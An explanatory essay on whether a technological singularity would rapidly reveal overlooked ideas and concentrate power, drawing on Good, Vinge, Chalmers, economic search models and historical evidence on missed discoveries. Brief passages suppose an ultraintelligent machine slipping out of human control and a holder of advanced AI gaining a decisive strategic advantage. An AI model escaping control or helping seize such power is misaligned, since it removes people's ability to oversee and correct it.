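# Would a technological singularity quickly reveal overlooked ideas and change who holds power?

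## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which artificial intelligence that can improve artificial intelligence sets off technological change too fast for people to predict or control. The singularity hypothesis is the claim that such a point lies ahead. Much of the writing about it concerns whether people could control machines far cleverer than themselves. Another argument is that such machines could search for new ideas much faster than people ever have, and might find in a few years much that people missed over centuries. Whoever controlled the machines would have those discoveries first, and could use them to gain economic, military or political power.

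The argument makes one claim about knowledge and another about power. Someone could believe that AI would discover a great deal and still doubt that its owners would gain power over anybody as a result.

### From Good to Chalmers

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958 a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, remarked that von Neumann seemed to mean ordinary progress, not superhuman minds. Others were already considering such minds, including Ashby (1956), who proposed building a machine for problems "beyond the human intellect" and thought that builders of average intelligence could start at once.

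The mechanism came from I. J. Good, a British statistician. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard and then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby. For slightly more money, they could build one with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. At that stage, Good expected science to develop explosively, meaning "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science".

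Good's better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated to 1965), states the argument more tightly. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that people who quote Good often omit. His predictions of when the machine would arrive were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in the later paper he thought it more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century.

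Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, added the claim about prediction. He wrote that animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection can work, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. He argued that machines running such simulations faster still would surpass people by a similar margin, and that at that point "our models must be discarded". Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. If the consequences were totally unpredictable, no one could forecast who would end up with power. An argument about power can therefore only concern the approach to a singularity and its early stages, where some present knowledge still applies.

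In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers stated the hypothesis as numbered premises, so that a critic has to say which one is false. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one that exceeds the most intelligent human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. His premises are that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. Each premise carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to prevent the research.

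Chalmers also distinguished a "speed explosion", in which machines become faster without becoming more intelligent. Suppose that machine designers need two years of their own working time to double the speed of their successors. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the infinite series adds up to four years. Chalmers noted that physics rules out infinite speed, but he thought the limits probably lie far above human speed and intelligence. He concluded that superintelligence will exist. He mentioned cures for all known diseases and an arms race of warring machines as possible consequences, but none of his premises concerns what the machines would discover or who would own the results.

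### Better AI and better everything else

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. AI systems do AI research, the research yields better AI systems, and those do more research. Whether this loop would speed up or fizzle out depends on the returns to research effort, a number that measures whether better AI speeds up further AI progress more than diminishing returns slow it down.

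A technology explosion is a rapid series of new technologies in many fields beyond AI, with AI doing the research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) illustrates the pace by compressing the century after 1925 into ten years. Physicists would discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. People would first walk on the moon in 1929.

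An intelligence explosion and a technology explosion could each happen without the other, though writers often treat them as one event. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, treat "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as names for the same chain of events. AI could become far better at writing AI software while drug trials took as long as they do now. Research in many fields could also speed up a great deal because AI researchers became numerous, even without a runaway improvement in AI. The argument about discoveries and power depends on at least a good part of a technology explosion, and an intelligence explosion is one way to get there.

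### Idea space

Idea space is the set of all possible ideas in a field, pictured as something that people or machines can search. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) similarly compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting any fish back. The fish in the shallows go first, and those that remain are shrewder and live deeper. The comparison explains why good ideas get harder to find, but it leaves out the possibility that researchers crowd into some areas and overlook easy ideas in others.

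An overlooked idea is one that people could have found or used with the knowledge and tools they had, but did not. Early theorem-proving programs provide a small example. Schoolbooks usually prove that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by drawing a line down the middle. Good described a computer's proof that needs no such line. It compares the triangle AOB, whose two equal sides meet at O, with the same triangle read backwards, BOA. The side OA equals OB, OB equals OA, and the angle at O is the same in both, so the triangles are congruent and the base angles are equal. Good thought some of these machine proofs were better than those the programmers would have come up with. Anyone who understood congruent triangles could have found this one, and Pappus of Alexandria had found it in the fourth century.

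An out-of-reach idea requires knowledge, instruments or mental capacity that people lacked. Before the microscope, for example, no physician could have seen bacteria. Vinge illustrated a lack of mental capacity by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's experience. He called a mind that is merely faster than a human one "weakly superhuman" and used "strong superhumanity" for a mind that differs from a human one in more than speed. A weakly superhuman machine could find many overlooked ideas. Ideas beyond human mental capacity would require a strongly superhuman machine, and some other out-of-reach ideas would require new instruments.

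Some overlooked ideas are already on record. Either somebody wrote them down and later workers forgot them, as with Pappus's proof, or half of the idea is in one field's journals and the other half is in another's. Other ideas were within reach but nobody tried them, perhaps because there were too many combinations to test. A chemist with a thousand substances can form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. At a hundred tests a day, the pairs would take nearly fourteen years and the triples about 4,500 years. A machine can look for forgotten and unconnected ideas by reading, but testing an untried mixture still requires somebody to mix it or a simulation good enough to replace the mixing.

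An idea that is out of reach can later become one that people overlook. Bacteria, for example, were out of reach until people had microscopes good enough to see them, and were overlooked from then until someone discovered them.

### The five premises

Written out in Chalmers's manner, the argument runs as follows.

1. Many valuable ideas remain unfound.
2. Advanced AI would search for them far faster, or far better, than people do.
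3. Experiments and other slow steps would not cancel the gain.
4. The discoveries would go first to whoever controls the AI.
5. The holder could turn them into power before others catch up.

The claim that many valuable ideas remain undiscovered is true or false regardless of whether AI exists. For AI to reveal ideas that people overlooked, a good share of the remaining ideas must be within reach of present knowledge and tools. If none were, AI might still make great discoveries, but people would not have overlooked them, because nobody could have made them earlier.

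MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that machines would search for ideas better than humans because AI researchers could be expert in many fields at once, carry insights from one to another, and spend the equivalent of thousands of human lifetimes on a single problem. An associate editor of the volume that included Good's 1962 essay had already raised two doubts. Some problems might be so intractable that even very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them, and human scientists might draw clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

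Research involves more than thinking, and any step that cannot speed up as much as the rest limits the pace of the whole. Chan and colleagues allow that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because it takes time to run experiments, set up supply chains for special materials and comply with regulation. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could race ahead even if particle physics did not. They add that AI could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and plan the rest far more carefully than any human team could.

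The premise about who gets the discoveries first also assumes that somebody controls the AI, which is easy to miss. Good's proviso about docility concerns this assumption. Vinge thought an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. If he was right, the question of which people gain power hardly arises. If people do keep control, the first to get the discoveries will most likely be a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI systems of its time. Such companies use their systems internally, often before or without releasing them, which is called internal deployment. Chan and colleagues note that systems that automate AI research are used inside the company first, and that much automation could happen without outsiders seeing it.

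The last premise concerns whether the first holder of a discovery can turn it into a product, a weapon or political influence before others catch up. Diffusion, the spread of the discovery to others, shortens the holder's lead. Chan and colleagues think a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, but they also list diffusion among the things that could preserve checks on power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Good worried about rival machines in 1962. He wanted there eventually to be only one, controlled by the United Nations, and he supposed that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would decide to connect to each other.

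The half of the conclusion about knowledge needs only the first three premises, that ideas remain, that AI searches better, and that slow steps do not cancel the gain. The half about power also needs control of the discoveries and time to exploit them. The discoveries could have been either overlooked or out of reach, since a new weapon is just as useful to its owner either way. If someone gave each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, supposing the ones before it were true, the half about knowledge would have a probability of about 51 percent and the half about power about 33 percent. The 80 percent figure is invented, but each added uncertain premise lowers the probability whatever figure is used.

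### How much of a singularity the argument needs

The full singularity hypothesis is a very strong claim. As Thorstad breaks it down, the general intelligence of machines grows at an accelerating rate, and this growth produces a discontinuity in human history. Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow for this. Intelligence that doubled every two years would need twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In Bostrom's model, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles within 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad rejects the hypothesis, but he distinguishes it from weaker economic claims that he finds contentious but worth serious consideration.

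The argument about discoveries can rest on one of those weaker claims. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what would happen to technology if AI matched human researchers and then grew only in quantity and efficiency. They use a standard equation from growth economics, in which the yearly growth rate of technology equals α × S^λ × A^(−β), where S is research effort, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. They set β at 2.4, which makes each advance take more effort than the last, as in Thorstad's pond. If research effort grows at 4 percent a year, close to its average over the past century, technology grows at a steady 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25 percent a year.

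A century of progress in a decade would take roughly a 600-fold rise in research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario assumes no software feedback loop and no further growth in the size of training runs. AI research effort still grows about fivefold a year in this scenario, or some ten-million-fold over ten years. By the equation, that would produce more than three hundred years of progress at the present rate. The equation covers only thinking, so they raise the required increase to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment, and still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. The calculation starts from the point when AI matches human researchers, so it is not evidence that AI will reach that point.

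Good also considered an even more modest possibility. He wrote in 1962 that people might have to be satisfied with machines "merely fantastically useful for information retrieval", and that even these would almost certainly transform scientific research. Such machines could recover forgotten ideas and connect distant fields without being cleverer than anyone. Assuming only a modest speed-up makes the argument's claim about knowledge easier to believe. But a modest speed-up also gives rivals more time to copy each discovery, which makes it harder for whoever holds the machines to gain power before rivals catch up.

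## How many good ideas have people overlooked?

The argument assumes that many valuable ideas remain unfound. Nobody can count them, but historians can examine how long known ideas were within reach before anyone found them. Researchers have also studied how scientists choose what to work on and what they overlook as a result.

### A treatment split between two sets of journals

In Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the small arteries of the fingers and toes close up. In the mid-1980s Don Swanson, an information scientist, noticed that two groups of medical articles together suggested a treatment. One group reported that dietary fish oil changes the blood, for example by making it less viscous. The other linked Raynaud's to blood viscosity and reported that changes like these might relieve it. Fish oil might therefore help Raynaud's patients. Swanson compared 25 articles from the first group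 with 34 from the second and found no citations or other bibliographic clues that connected the two. He was the first to publish the hypothesis, in 1986. He called conclusions of this kind "undiscovered public knowledge".

In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989) randomly assigned 32 patients to fish oil or an olive oil placebo in a double-blind trial. The fish-oil group took twelve capsules a day, containing a total of 3.96 grams of eicosapentaenoic acid, an omega-3 fatty acid. Swanson reported in a letter to an information science journal that the researchers concluded the supplements may help patients tolerate cold and delay the spasm of the blood vessels.

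This was one small trial with a cautious conclusion. The researchers also gave a physiological reason for running it, that omega-3 fatty acids improve how blood vessels respond when tissue is short of blood. Somebody could have reasoned that way without having read Swanson. The idea went unpublished until 1986, but someone else might have published it soon afterward if he hadn't.

*Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (Sourati and Evans, 2023) reports that later experiments supported several of Swanson's hypotheses. Many other facts remain unconnected. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* reports that scientists ever connect only a small percentage of the known relations between compounds, genes and diseases, and that they make discoveries faster from facts that lie close together in the citation network. But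 some connections may be missing because somebody tried the combination and it failed, or because nobody had the money to try it. The number of unconnected facts is therefore a poor guide to how many good ideas would come from connecting them.

### Papers that nobody cited for decades

A "sleeping beauty" is a scientific paper that other researchers rarely cite for years and then suddenly cite often. Earlier studies had found few, but their counts depended on how long a gap and how many citations each study required. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, devised a score that needs no such cut-offs. They computed it for 22,379,244 papers in the Web of Science, a database that covers the natural and social sciences, and for 384,649 physics papers.

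They call the score the beauty coefficient, B. Let c_t be the number of citations a paper receives in year t after publication, and let t_m be the year in which its citations peak. Draw a straight line from the count in year 0 to the count in the peak year, and let ℓ_t be the height of that line in year t. Then

B = the sum, from t = 0 to t = t_m, of (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t).

A paper that gets no citations in its first ten years and then peaks at ten citations in year 10 scores 45. If it gets no citations until year 50 and then peaks at ten, it scores 245.

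The scores run continuously from ordinary papers to sleeping beauties, and Ke and colleagues concluded that late recognition is not exceptional. But much of that range reflects modest delays. The top 1 percent, some 220,000 papers, begins at a score of about 33, and the first invented paper above would exceed that with only ten citations. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019), which does use cut-offs, gives a paper with few or no citations in its first five years about a one in a thousand chance of becoming a sleeping beauty.

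The fifteen highest-scoring papers include Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper on adsorption and a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson, both of which saw their citations rise sharply in 2002. But an idea can be in wide use while the paper that introduced it is rarely cited. Pearson's paper is a founding text of principal component analysis, which statisticians used for much of the twentieth century while often citing later authors. The list also includes the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete. Its citations rose sharply in 1994, but Niels Bohr had published a reply to it within the year.

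Some of the other papers became valuable only after later developments gave them a use. Hummers and Offeman published a recipe for graphitic oxide in 1958, and citations surged from 2007, soon after physicists isolated graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon for which graphitic oxide is a useful starting material. It would be odd to blame chemists in 1960 for overlooking that use. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of a small social network went almost unnoticed for about thirty years, until network scientists began using it to test methods for detecting communities.

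Ke and colleagues also found that for about 80 percent of the thousand top-scoring papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. As with fish oil, the people who published an idea and the people who could use it mostly worked in different fields.

### Inventions that came late

Some ideas were feasible long before anyone wrote them down. The economist Alex Tabarrok collected examples in *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2010), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. One is the randomised trial, in which chance decides who receives a treatment. Tabarrok thinks Aristotle or one of his students could have proposed it, and that it would have changed the world. Another is experimental economics, which Adam Smith could have invented but only took off in the 1960s. Tabarrok suspects that such ideas, unlike other new ones, face the objection that somebody would already have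 tried them if they were any good.

Mechanical inventions are easier to check, because a historian can ask which parts they needed. Crawford (2019) does this in *Why did we wait so long for the bicycle?* A Venetian engineer described a human-powered carriage in the early 1400s, and inventors tried to build one for centuries. They stuck to four-wheeled carriages, which were presumably too large and heavy to be practical. In 1817 Karl von Drais, a forest official in Baden, built a wooden machine with two wheels in line and iron tyres. It had no pedals, so the rider pushed off the ground with his feet, and Drais reached twelve miles an hour on it.

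Crawford considers several possible reasons the bicycle came so late. He gives little weight to roads, since people can ride on dirt, and cyclists were among those who later campaigned for better surfaces. IEEE Spectrum's *It Took the Bicycle 200 Years to Find Its Way* gives roads more weight, arguing that Drais's machine was heavy and clumsy and there were too few hard roads for it. Competition from horses does not explain much either, because a bicycle was cheaper to buy and keep. Materials explain more, and Crawford thinks a commercially successful bicycle probably needed advances in both materials and manufacturing. Drais needed only wood and iron, but the craze for his machine faded after 1819. Pedals were in use by the 1860s, John Starley's successful chain-driven model came in 1885, and John Dunlop's inflatable tyre followed in 1888.

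The two-wheeled layout was thus an overlooked idea, but someone who thought of it in 1500 would have had only a curiosity. The bicycle that millions of people bought could not be built until the late nineteenth century.

The flying shuttle is a stronger example of an overlooked idea. Weavers had thrown the ordinary shuttle by hand for some five thousand years before John Kay sped up the work in 1733 with a little wood and string. The economic historian Anton Howes, whom Crawford quotes, notes that Kay needed no special skill or science, and that labour-saving devices of this kind were illegal. Competitors pirated the design at once, so there was demand for it. The cotton gin, a wooden box with a wire mesh and a toothed drum, was also simple enough for plantation owners to copy by hand. Crawford explains such delays by arguing that societies need spare wealth to support inventors, and that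 people often do not think of improving things.

On his blog, The Roots of Progress, Crawford also sets a standard for the opposite claim, that an invention had to wait for some other technology. He looks for a strong motive, several earlier attempts, and a new component that made a measurable difference. The computer meets this standard because people wanted faster calculation and had already built working machines when the vacuum tube made them about a thousand times faster. The flying shuttle did not have to wait for any comparable component.

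Cases like Kay's seem to be a minority. Brian Potter used the AI model Claude to estimate how early each of a wide range of inventions could have appeared, and Tabarrok reported the results in a second *Ideas Behind Their Time* post (2026). Most of the inventions could not have come much sooner. Powered flight, for example, needed a light and powerful engine, which existed from about 1880. That made the late 1880s the earliest feasible date, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. The stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete were very late, and canning and the Jacquard loom were quite late. The dates are rough because they are a language model's judgements about events that never happened. Even so, they suggest that engineers of the past did not overlook many easy machines. Crawford believes gaps of several decades have become much rarer, because several funded teams now start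 work as soon as an invention looks possible.

### Where scientists look

Modern science has far more researchers than Kay's England had weavers with time to tinker, but they may be searching the same places. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) modelled scientific knowledge as a network that experiments gradually uncover. They used millions of biomedical articles published over thirty years to work out how scientists choose their next experiment, and compared those choices with more efficient strategies. They found that biomedical scientists choose conservatively, staying close to molecules already known to be important, and that taking more risks and repeating less would uncover the network faster, especially in mature fields. This result concerns the pace of discovery more than its value, since a strategy that uncovers more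 of the network may not find its most valuable links.

Caution makes sense for the individual scientist. Colleagues are more likely to ignore unusual work, and the larger reward if it succeeds does not make up for the extra risk.

Sourati and Evans tried to measure which ideas scientists are in a position to think of. They built a network in which each article links the materials, properties and authors that appear in it, and simulated random walks across it. A walk might start at ferroelectricity, a reversible electric polarisation, pass to someone who has written about it, and then reach the material lead titanate, which that person once worked with. If many walks connect a property to a material, some scientist is likely to make the same connection.

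To test the method, they used only articles published before 2001 to pick, from about 100,000 inorganic compounds, the fifty most likely candidates for each of three energy-related properties. They then compared these picks with discoveries published up to 2018. The picks were about twice as accurate, on average, as those of a model trained only on the articles' text. For COVID-19 therapies, 36 to 38 percent of their picks entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10 percent of the text-only model's. Knowing who had worked on what made it possible to predict much of what scientists found next, which is strong evidence that scientists search near their existing work.

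Sourati and Evans then reversed the method to look for ideas that scientists would probably not reach. They scored each candidate on its plausibility, using the text of past articles, and on its distance in the network from people who study the property. A coefficient β, from −1 to 1, set the balance between the two scores. At −1 the method selects the candidates most familiar to the experts, at 0 it selects by plausibility alone, and at 1 it selects the candidates most remote from the experts, regardless of plausibility.

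As β rose above zero, scientists later published far fewer of the picks. They also generally took longer to reach the ones they did publish, a pattern that held for 70 percent of the diseases in the study. Sourati and Evans judged the unpublished picks using calculations from physical theory and data on how proteins interact. The picks' average promise held up until β reached about 0.4, and in the cases they investigated it rose above that of published discoveries before it fell. The best balance was between 0.2 and 0.3, where hypotheses still looked likely to work but scientists were very unlikely to propose them.

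This is the most direct evidence that good ideas lie where few people look, but it rests on calculated scores. Sourati and Evans had these scores for only about 45 percent of the properties, and a drug that scores well because it acts near the right proteins may still be useless or toxic in a patient. They also considered only pairings of a known material with a known property, which leaves out most of what people mean by a new idea.

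### Ideas that several people had at once

People have often hit on the same idea at the same time, which should seldom happen if good ideas are often overlooked for decades. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 cases. According to *What Technology Wants* (Kelly, 2010), the two sociologists found them by searching biographies, letters and notebooks for the years from 1420 to 1901. Five inventors had claims to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railway. Ogburn and Thomas thought that once railways and electric motors existed, the electric railway was bound to follow.

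The sociologist Robert Merton proposed in 1961 that every discovery is in principle a multiple one, made independently by more than one person. Where only one discoverer is known, news of the discovery may have stopped others from finishing their work. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. The second condition makes his view compatible with many overlooked ideas, because it leaves out questions that few people are asking, as was once the case with whether fish oil would help cold fingers.

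The legal scholar Mark Lemley made the strongest claim about technology in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012). He wrote that surveys of hundreds of significant new technologies show that two or more teams invented almost all of them independently and at nearly the same time. The exceptions often came from an accident or a mistake in an experiment. Responding to an earlier version in *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011), Howells and Katznelson accused him of getting the facts wrong about Edison, the Wright brothers, James Watt and Alexander Fleming, among others. Lemley rejected the criticism in *Lemley Responds* (2011). Disputes like this depend partly on how broadly one describes an invention, since many people made electric lamps that glowed but fewer made one that lasted long enough to sell.

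### How often would someone else have found it?

Lists of simultaneous discoveries show that duplication happens, but not how common it is, because nobody compiled them from a complete set of ideas. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy looked for studies that come closer to a census. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists, 1.2 percent said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were on average halfway through their projects, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 percent. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein structure in a shared database, more than one team had independently worked out 2.9 percent of the proteins. Disputes over who invented first amounted to only about 0.02 percent of some 6.3 million American patent applications.

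Clancy used these rates to estimate roughly how long an idea would go undiscovered if its discoverer had given up. If someone else has a 2 to 3 percent chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is between 54 percent (0.97^20) and 67 percent (0.98^20). On these figures, most ordinary findings would have gone unpublished for at least two decades without their original discoverers. The estimate assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, though it might rise as researchers learn more about related topics.

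Important ideas are less likely to be overlooked. Proteins that more than one team had solved drew 26 citations over five years, against 17 for the rest, and proteins that looked promising beforehand attracted many more teams. If an important idea has a 10 percent chance of being discovered each year, the chance that it is still missing after twenty years drops to 12 percent. Clancy concludes that the ideas most at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only after somebody has worked them out.

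Lemley and Ogburn studied famous technologies, which many people were trying to build, whereas few people were looking for the flying shuttle or Swanson's hypothesis. This difference explains much of the apparent conflict between the two bodies of evidence. There are probably very many overlooked ideas, but most are minor, and the valuable ones are concentrated among those that did not look valuable in advance. A machine that ranked ideas as human experts do would tend to miss the same ones.

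The historical record can also make overlooked ideas seem either rarer or more common than they are. Historians notice when two people make the same discovery, because the two tend to quarrel over the credit, but an idea that nobody has had leaves no trace. Even a list of late inventions contains only those that somebody eventually made, so it cannot show how many are still missing. On the other hand, researchers usually drop a problem once someone else has published the answer, so counts of duplicate discoveries leave out anyone who would have found the answer a little later.

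Wars and political divisions partly remove this second bias, because each side works without seeing the other's results. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85 percent. The topics of the two sides' papers drifted further apart each year, which would be unexpected if existing knowledge dictated the next discovery. Soviet and American mathematicians also diverged during the Cold War. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. After the Soviet Union opened up, he learned that mathematicians there had worked extensively on such problems. Yet the total number of papers and citations to them changed little once the two sides could communicate, which suggests either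 that the most important results had already reached the other side or that each side had found them independently.

To estimate how many good ideas people overlook, Clancy suggests taking the hundred most cited Soviet mathematics papers that nobody had communicated outside the country and counting how many had an American counterpart. If eighty did, then a large and able research community had missed about a fifth of the important results within its reach. The true share would probably be higher, since both sides are most likely to have found the easiest ideas.

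## How much does a faster search improve the best idea found?

How much a faster search improves the best idea found depends on how quickly ideas become rarer as their value rises. A machine that tries a million times as many ideas as people have will probably not find one a million times better. A faster search finds far better ideas if outstanding ideas are only somewhat rarer than good ones, but even a huge increase in speed may achieve little if they are vastly rarer or if value has a ceiling.

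### The best of many draws

Suppose that every idea somebody tries is a random draw from the same pool, independent of all the other draws, and that only the best idea counts. A farmer, for example, plants the best variety of wheat available and has no use for the second best. Let p(x) be the chance that a single draw is worth more than x. The chance that none of N draws beats x is then

(1 − p(x))^N.

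Now choose x so that only one idea in N is better, which means that p(x) = 1/N. For large N, the chance that no draw beats this x is about 37 percent. If only one idea in 10N is better than x, the chance rises to about 90 percent. The best draw therefore tends to land near the value of x for which

N × p(x) = 1.

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) proves a more exact version of this rule for any continuous distribution of values, with or without a ceiling. To use the rule, one writes p(x) for a particular distribution and solves for x.

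The first case is a pool whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Here p(x) = 1 − x, so the best of N draws is about 1 − 1/N. After a million draws, the best value found is within about a millionth of the ceiling, so more searching can add almost nothing. The efficiency of a heat engine has a similar ceiling, which depends on the temperatures it runs between.

On a bell curve, p(x) falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), where x counts standard deviations above the average, so the best draw is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average, where ln is the natural logarithm. With an exponential tail, p(x) = e^(−θx), where θ is the rate at which the tail falls. Each further unit of value makes ideas rarer by the same factor, and the best draw is about ln N / θ. With a power-law tail, p(x) = x^(−a), and each doubling of value makes ideas rarer by the same factor. If a = 2, ideas worth at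 least twice as much are a quarter as common. The best draw is about N^(1/a).

| How values are distributed | Best of N draws | N = a million | N = a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly between 0 and 1 | 1 − 1/N | 0.999999 | 0.999999999999 |
| Bell curve (standard deviations) | √(2 ln N) | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| Exponential tail, θ = 1 | ln N / θ | 13.8 | 27.6 |
| Power-law tail, a = 2 | N^(1/a) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

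A millionfold increase in tries thus adds about two standard deviations to the best value under the bell curve, doubles it under the exponential tail and multiplies it by a thousand under the power law. The bell-curve formula slightly overestimates the best values, whose true averages are about 4.9 and 7.1 standard deviations, but the gain is nearly the same.

A bell curve can still allow a large gain if it describes the logarithm of an idea's value. If each standard deviation multiplies the value by about 2.7, going from a million draws to a trillion makes the best idea about nine times as valuable.

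All four searches break the record equally often. After N draws, the chance that the next one beats them all is about 1/N, whatever the distribution. Jones gives the example of daily temperatures. If each were an independent draw, the chance that today is the hottest of K days would be 1/K. Adding up these chances from the millionth draw to the trillionth gives about 14 new records. The searches differ in how much each record improves on the last. A typical record adds about a sixth of a standard deviation on the bell curve and one unit under the exponential tail, but it raises the best value by about 65 percent under the power law.

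Much of the gain from a sudden increase in speed comes early. Suppose people have tried a million ideas, and a machine then tries a million every day. If the quality of ideas follows a power law with a = 2, the best idea becomes about 19 times as good in the first year. In the second year it improves by only 41 percent, because the machine only doubles the number of ideas tried. If quality follows a bell curve, the gain is about one standard deviation in the first year and a tenth of one in the second. A fast search that runs at a constant speed therefore produces a burst of discoveries at first and fewer later. To keep up the pace, its owner has to keep adding machines or making them faster.

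Improving on the best idea takes fewer tries in a neglected field. If people have tried a thousand ideas in a field, another thousand tries give an even chance of beating the best of them, while a field where people have tried a million needs another million for the same chance. If scientists crowd together as much as Rzhetsky and colleagues found, a machine could make quick gains by searching neglected fields, unless scientists avoid those fields because they contain little of value.

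### Why steady progress takes more researchers

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997) uses this kind of search to explain why the number of patents and productivity growth in the United States stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment grew sixfold. In the model, researchers draw new production techniques at random, and industry uses the best technique found so far for each good. A draw leads to a patent only if it beats the existing best.

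Suppose the total number of techniques tried grows by 4 percent a year. If researchers have tried N techniques for a good, they try 0.04N more this year, and each new technique has about a 1/N chance of setting a record. The expected number of records is therefore 0.04 per good every year. The number of patents stays constant even as the number of researchers rises, because the extra researchers only make up for the greater difficulty of beating the record.

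Productivity can still grow steadily if each record is, on average, a fixed percentage better than the last. That requires the productivity of techniques, or at least of the best ones, to follow a power law with exponent *a*. Productivity's growth rate then equals the growth rate of the number of draws divided by *a*. If *a* is 2 and the number of draws grows 4 percent a year, productivity grows 2 percent a year. Kortum's earlier working paper, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, explains that firms keep paying for harder searches because a larger economy makes each patent more valuable.

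MacAskill and Moorhouse give growth rates for the past century of 4 percent a year for research effort and 1.25 percent for technology. If the number of ideas tried grew at the same rate as research effort, a is roughly 3.2. Ten times as many tries would then roughly double the level of technology, and a million times as many would multiply it by about 75. But this estimate comes from a period in which research effort grew far less than a millionfold. Nobody knows whether the tail has the same shape that far out, or whether some fields reach a limit first.

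### Combining old ideas

In Kortum's model, researchers draw new techniques from a pool, regardless of where those techniques come from. Many ideas are combinations of older ones, and the number of possible combinations grows very fast as ideas are added. If each ingredient can be in or out of a recipe, 20 ingredients allow 2^20, or about a million, recipes, and 40 allow about a trillion. Going from 20 ingredients to 40 therefore multiplies the number of possible draws by about a million, the same increase as in the table's example.

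Weitzman (1998), *Recombinant Growth*, builds a theory of economic growth on this observation. In the theory, new ideas come from pairing old ones, much as a plant-breeding station crosses existing varieties to get better ones. The possible crosses soon outnumber those the station could grow. Weitzman concluded that people's ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones ultimately limits growth. A machine that only suggested more combinations would add to a set of possible ideas that is already too large to process.

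Without this limit, models of recombination can behave very differently. *Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets in a Simple Model of Technological Evolution* (2022) studies an economy in which any combination of existing goods has a small chance of yielding a useful new one. In a simplified version where one pair in a hundred succeeds, ten goods make 45 pairs, so the economy gains a new good about every two rounds. A thousand goods make 499,500 pairs and yield about 5,000 new goods in a single round. The number of goods grows slowly for a long time and then explodes. This explosion depends on trying every combination in every round, which nobody could do in a real economy.

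Jones brought combinations into Kortum's model. He let researchers add ingredients to a cookbook and learn the value of every recipe that the ingredients allow. With N ingredients there are 2^N recipes, and if their values have an exponential tail, the best one is worth about

ln(2^N) / θ = N × ln 2 / θ.

The value of the best recipe grows with the logarithm of the number of recipes, and that number grows exponentially with the number of ingredients, so doubling the ingredients doubles the value of the best recipe. If researchers add ingredients at a steady percentage rate, productivity grows at the same rate. Jones's model produces steady growth with a much thinner tail than the power law Kortum needed, because its number of draws grows much faster than the steady rate Kortum assumed.

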